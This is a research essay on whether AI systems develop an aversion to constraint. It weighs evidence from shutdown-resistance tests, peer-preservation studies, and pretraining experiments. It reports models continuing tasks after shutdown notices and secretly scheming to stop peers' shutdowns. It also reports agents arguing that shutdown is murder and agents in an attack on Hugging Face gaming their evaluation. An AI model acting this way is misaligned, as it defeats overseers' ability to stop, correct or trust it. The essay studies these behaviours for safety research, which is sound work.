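Part of the public dispute about this argument is whether it depends on the human example. Turner and colleagues name the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating machines like people. These skeptics hold that humans want to dominate because of how they evolved, and that intelligence by itself doesn't produce that desire.

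Stuart Russell replies that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An article in Scientific American argues that a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. According to the article, the robot would want to survive because it can't achieve its purpose if it is dead, not because the wish is innate or because people put it there.

Even if Pinker and LeCun are right that evolution gave humans the desire to dominate, it doesn't follow that machines will let people switch them off. Russell's robot doesn't need that desire to resist shutdown. It would resist only because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were switched off.

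But Russell's example only covers a robot that has one instruction and cares about nothing else. A person fetching coffee also cares about the other customers, which is why Melanie Mitchell's example of such a person seemed so harmless. If the robot understands the instruction as "fetch coffee unless I tell you to stop", then shutdown no longer makes it fail. The practical disagreement is about whether developers can reliably give machines such goals, and neither evolution nor the coffee example settles that.

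### Resistance as a means

The argument supports instrumental resistance in a machine if a limit would obstruct its unfinished task, it can do something about the limit, and resisting would set back its goals less than complying would. This resistance should be selective. A machine that needs one website for its task may try to get around a block on that site and ignore blocks on sites it doesn't need.

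This argument gives us no reason to expect an agent to be averse to constraints for their own sake. If an agent resents being blocked from a website it will never need, its goal doesn't explain the resentment. It could have learned to resent such blocks if keeping its options open had usually helped it, as animals may have learned to value choice, but the aversion would then come from its training rather than from having a goal. The argument also doesn't imply that the agent feels confined.

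Humans fit the theory, since we have goals and usually resist people who get in our way. But this is weak evidence for it, because natural selection might have made us resist even if the theory were false. If resistance in humans is almost certain under the theory and has a probability of 0.9 under natural selection alone, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. The case for the theory doesn't depend on evidence from humans, though. The theory would easily pass Mariscal's test for universal claims, because it relies on probability and on what it means to pursue a goal, not on Earth's history.

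The human example is more useful for showing how other values restrain the tendency to resist limits. Most people could use more money but don't rob banks, and many would stop what they were doing if someone they trusted asked them to. An agent built to pursue goals has one of our reasons for resisting limits. Its training determines whether it also has anything like our reasons for accepting them.

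## What present AI systems add as evidence

An engineer trying to predict the traits of artificial minds would learn more from a second kind of intelligence, unrelated to ours, than from billions more people. Language models are useful to study because they hold conversations and carry out long tasks, and researchers can put the same model through the same test a thousand times, which nobody can do with an octopus. But these models are related to us, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

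When an AI system trained on human writing describes itself as having a human trait, the description adds little evidence that artificial minds have that trait, because the system might have produced the same description without having it. If its developers also trained it to avoid certain subjects, its silence on those subjects adds little either.

Language models first learn to predict human text (pretraining), and that text is full of complaints about rules. Developers then train the models to be helpful and to follow instructions (post-training). When a model resists a limit, it may be copying what people write. When it complies, post-training may have removed an aversion to constraint, or may only have taught the model not to show it.

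### How far a test result should move the engineer

Some assumed numbers show the effect of copying. Suppose the engineer's credence that a language model has an aversion to constraint is 0.30. If it does, she gives resistance in a test a probability of 0.8. If it doesn't, she still gives resistance a probability of 0.6, because the model may act out something it has read or misunderstand its instructions. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, so seeing resistance raises her odds from 0.43 to 0.57 and her credence only to 0.36.

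A model's lack of resistance is weaker evidence if the model was trained to comply. Suppose such training removes three-quarters of visible resistance, whether or not the model has the aversion. The table compares three cases, again with assumed inputs and a starting credence of 0.30.

| Case | Chance of resistance with the aversion | Chance without it | Credence if the model resists | Credence if it doesn't |
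|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little copying, no training for compliance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Much copying, no training for compliance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Much copying, then training for compliance | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

In the last case, which is closest to a commercial language model, neither result moves her far from 0.30.

Each additional model adds less evidence than an independent case would, because the models learned from much the same text and their developers use similar methods. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise her credence to 0.88. But if the correlation between any two models is 0.8, even 17 models count as only 17/(1 + 16 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent cases.

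How much this matters depends on what the engineer wants to predict. If her machine is a language-model agent, tests of similar agents are the best evidence she has about it, because an agent that copied an aversion from humans still has that aversion. These tests are much weaker evidence about minds in general, because a copied trait doesn't show that another kind of mind would develop it without humans to copy.

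### Shutdown tests

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a US group. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes them in detail. Palisade asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Their developers have released newer models since these three came out in 2025.

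The results depended heavily on the wording. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task reduced its rate to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

Press reports made the resistance to shutdown sound more uniform than it was. TRT World reported that both Grok 4 and o3 resisted even under clarified instructions, which is consistent with Thorstad's figures but leaves out the difference between 72% and 2%. It also reported that models resisted more often after reading that they would never run again. That looks like a fear of death, and is one of the findings the engineer would most like to see explained.

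Rajamanoharan and Nanda offer an explanation for most of the behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reanalysis from Google DeepMind. They built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times with each set of instructions. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around before shutting down.

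| What the model read | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Compliance takes priority over everything else, with clear directions for how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

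OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 trials of each. Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials with the clear instructions, so we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate with that wording is below about 0.3%. The team doesn't claim that the wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's clarifications worked less well in the team's test.

The last row of the table matters most for the engineer because it tests for instrumental resistance. Gemini had already finished its problems, so shutting down could not interrupt them, and it shut down every time. Its written reasoning was consistent with this. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or save its progress.

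The threat of being wiped made no difference once the instructions were clear. Palisade found more resistance with "never run again", but that may depend on instructions that leave the model room to choose. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but the test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

A reader of the post objected that a model given clear instructions might still reason that shutdown would get in the way of its goal, but care more about doing as it was told. He expected this reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that the results require only a narrow version of it, in which shutdown would stop the model's particular task, though the model might also have a general tendency to preserve itself. The reader answered that the narrow version was what worried him.

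The two disagree about how dangerous the behaviour is, but both explain it as a means to an end, and neither claims that the models dislike shutdown for its own sake. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave a similarly mundane explanation for July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It judged that the OpenAI agents behind the attack seemed driven mainly by understanding how their evaluation scored them.

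Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. He reads many of the other results as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair as a description of how the models behave under clear instructions, but it is weaker as evidence about their underlying disposition, because a model trained to obey emphatic instructions would produce the same results whether or not it minded obeying.

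### Protecting other models

Unfinished tasks can't explain every case in which an AI model resists shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, tested whether one AI model would protect another from shutdown. The researchers gave each model a job, such as assessing another model's work, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done faithfully. The paper reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected the other model, at rates of up to 99%, though nobody had told them to. They protected even peers that they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more.

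*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash acted to prevent the shutdown of a peer with which it had a good history. Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 31% of trials when a peer was present and in 1% when it was alone.

That last comparison is hard to reconcile with a standing aversion to being shut down. The shutdown was equally restrictive in both cases, but the model resisted about 30 times as often when it had a peer. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash explained that its peer would "lose its partner". If we take this at face value, the model resisted for its peer's sake. People do this too without being averse to constraint, as when someone who has no objection to laws lies to protect a friend from the police.

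Kahn contrasts the study with research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. Those researchers found that earlier cases of models scheming to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts stressing the importance of the assigned goal. Without such language the risk dropped to almost nothing, and business users hardly ever write such prompts. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her results therefore need another explanation, which she said her team doesn't yet have.

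Researchers at Stuttgart and Oxford removed the competing goal altogether. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) names the Stuttgart researcher who led the team. As etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) describes the study, the researchers gave groups of agents no task that a shutdown would interrupt and simply asked them to explore their surroundings. Across 17 models, agents acted to stop a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of trials, compared with 8.4% in control trials. (The figure is a share of trials, although some headlines turned it into a share of agents resisting their own shutdown.)

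Several conditions changed the rate:

- Agents intervened more often when there were more of them and when the shutdown seemed more final.
- They intervened less often for an agent they didn't know.
- An explicit ban lowered the rate but didn't bring it to zero.
- Presenting shutdown as routine lowered it considerably.
- An unrelated task stopped the behaviour almost completely, but the rate rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

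The unrelated task is the most informative condition. If agents had a strong and lasting motive to keep their partners running, we would expect it to persist while they worked on something else. An agent that has nothing to do but look around and then finds a plan to shut down its partner is in a situation common in fiction, where characters rarely ignore such a plan. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), the researchers themselves think that the systems reproduce behaviour and arguments from their training data, and stress that the results don't show consciousness.

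The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers list other possibilities, including role-playing, an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a genuine motive to preserve. Fortune (2026) quotes them as suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or something like solidarity. These explanations make different predictions, which we can compare with the results so far.

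| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| An unfinished task | Resistance stops when the task is done | Well for the shutdown tests, poorly for the protection of peers |
| Acting out human stories | The rate depends on companions, finality and how the scene is set | Well for most of the protection results |
| Too broad an idea of harm | Models protect others more than themselves, and may object openly | Well for some models |
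| A strong motive to keep AI systems running | Resistance persists across wordings and distractions | Poorly |

Aversion to constraint isn't in the table because none of these experiments tests for it directly. They all concern shutdown, which is only one kind of constraint, and most of the recent ones concern the shutdown of another AI. None of them tests for reactance by taking away an option the model doesn't need.

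### What models say about their limits

Some models have also produced moral arguments against shutdown. AOinform reports that some agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford study appealed to ethics or claimed a right to self-defence. One compared shutting down another system to murder if this destroyed data tied to its memory or identity. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would have led to a peer's shutdown. It called them "unethical" and "harmful", and argued that the peer deserved a chance to appeal.

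The mimicry argument implies that these statements are weak evidence of what the models are like. A human lawyer, friend or novelist might offer any of the justifications above, so an agent with no aversions could write them all if it had read a great deal about rights and murder.

Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. Anthropic publishes a constitution, a document it uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models. According to Kahn, it states that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models it no longer sells, and look for ways to do so even if the company closes. Kahn thinks this might give Claude the idea that preventing the deletion of models is important, though the document doesn't tell Claude to preserve itself or its peers. A Claude model that objects to a deletion may therefore be repeating something its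 developer taught it.

The same problem affects reassuring statements. If a developer has trained a chatbot to say it is content with its limits, whether or not it has an aversion to them, hearing it say so doesn't help the engineer tell whether it has one.

Researchers sometimes read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, hoping to get more honest answers. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers asked models to write this reasoning on a scratch pad and told them that nobody would monitor it. That assurance may remove one reason to conceal something, but the models still learned how to write such reasoning from people. Song also told Kahn that models gave different justifications for what they did. If the justification changes while the behaviour stays the same, we should doubt that any one justification is the cause.

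Written reasoning can still help us find out how a model has interpreted a test. Google DeepMind used another copy of Gemini to classify the model's thoughts after the shutdown message, and people checked a sample of the classifications. In 33% of the trials where Gemini failed to comply, its thoughts included the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge. That share rose to 89% in the version with an advance warning, where failures were rarer. If a model takes a shutdown message for a puzzle, we learn little about how it would respond to a shutdown it believed was real.

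We trust people's reports about themselves partly because we can check them. If a friend says she hates being told what to do, we can see whether she turns down well-paid jobs with strict managers. Experimenters could check a model's reports in a similar way by asking how much reward it would give up to escape each of fifty unfamiliar restrictions, and later offering it exactly those trades. If its answers predicted its choices, they would be good evidence of a disposition, though not of a feeling.

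### Changing what models read

If resistance comes from training text, changing the text should change the resistance. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data.

The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Their filter flagged about 9% of the documents. They trained the last two versions on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

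The researchers then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action was what the developers would want, and the other would help with a wide range of goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios.

| What the model read about AI | Unwanted choices, situations like those in the invented documents | Unwanted choices, other situations |
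|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would make the unwanted choice half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The difference is small and disappears in the right-hand column. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover.

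All four versions then received the same post-training, which reduced these differences but didn't remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI made the unwanted choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the version trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has been trained on more examples of it.

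The invented documents about well-behaved AI also worked when they were added only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining. After post-training, models trained this way made the unwanted choice in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% for models trained on the documents throughout pretraining.

The experiment has important limits. The models were far less capable than leading ones, they answered multiple-choice questions instead of carrying out actions, and the researchers trained each version only once. The questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant would behave, which may differ from what the model itself would do with real tools. But the experiment's controlled comparisons give better evidence about causes than any number of transcripts.

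Present AI systems also complicate the idea that machines copy human traits. People have written a great deal about their own resentment of limits and about machines that rebel. A model might resist shutdown because it learned from this writing either how an agent behaves when threatened or how computers behave in films. Only the first would be a case of a machine picking up a human trait. In the second case, the model would have learned a human belief about machines and made it true by acting on it.

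Tice and colleagues removed text about AI but left in the novels, court records and forum posts where people resent rules. The remaining 22% to 31% of unwanted choices may come partly from that material, or the models may have been guessing on some questions. Removing human resentment from the text would be much harder than removing mentions of HAL 9000, because resentment appears in writing on almost every subject.

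Adding 1% to a model's training text can reduce unwanted choices by about four-fifths, so the rate we observe in present models partly reflects decisions about what text to train them on. The rate describes models trained on this text in this way, not intelligence in general, and the developers of the engineer's machine may have made different decisions.

### A test that depends less on human writing

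A more independent test would use agents that had never learned from human text. Experimenters could train simple agents from scratch in a simulated world without words, rewarding them only for finding things there. Nothing in the training would select for escaping predators or rivals.

Each agent would live in a building with two doors to the same room. For half the agents, both doors would work until the experimenters locked one after long training. For the other half, the second door would never have worked. All the agents could still reach the room just as quickly, so the lock would not reduce their reward. The experimenters would then let the agents give up a small part of their reward to open the second door, and compare how much the two groups gave up. To allow for habit and curiosity, they would check whether the agents kept doing this after plenty of experience with the lock.

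Researchers could also vary the training, so that some agents usually get better rewards when they have several options, while others do best by following a signal. If only the first group gave up rewards to reopen a useless door, that would support the explanation that learners come to value choice because it has usually led to better rewards. If both groups did, the cause might be something more general.

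This test would help separate survival from reward as explanations, which the pigeon result couldn't do. After learning that pigeons prefer free choice, the engineer had credences of 0.1 each for culture and rivals as the cause of our aversion, and 0.4 each for survival and reward. Suppose that agents trained where having a choice brought more reward would give something up to reopen the door with probability 0.8 if reward is the cause, and 0.2 otherwise. These inputs are assumed, like the earlier ones. If the agents make that trade, her credence in reward rises to 0.73 and her credence in culture falls to 0.05. If they don't, both credences become 0.14.

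Her machine had a 50% chance of sharing our culture and a 50% chance of sharing our reward. The probability that it also shares our aversion would therefore rise from 25% to 39% if the agents pay, and fall to 14% if they don't.

Agents this simple might not give anything up to get past a locked door because they can't represent a lost option, in which case the result would be weak evidence about more capable machines. The experimenters could check for this by first putting food behind the door. If an agent won't give anything up even to reach the food, it has failed to understand the lock, and its indifference to a useless door isn't evidence that it accepts constraint.
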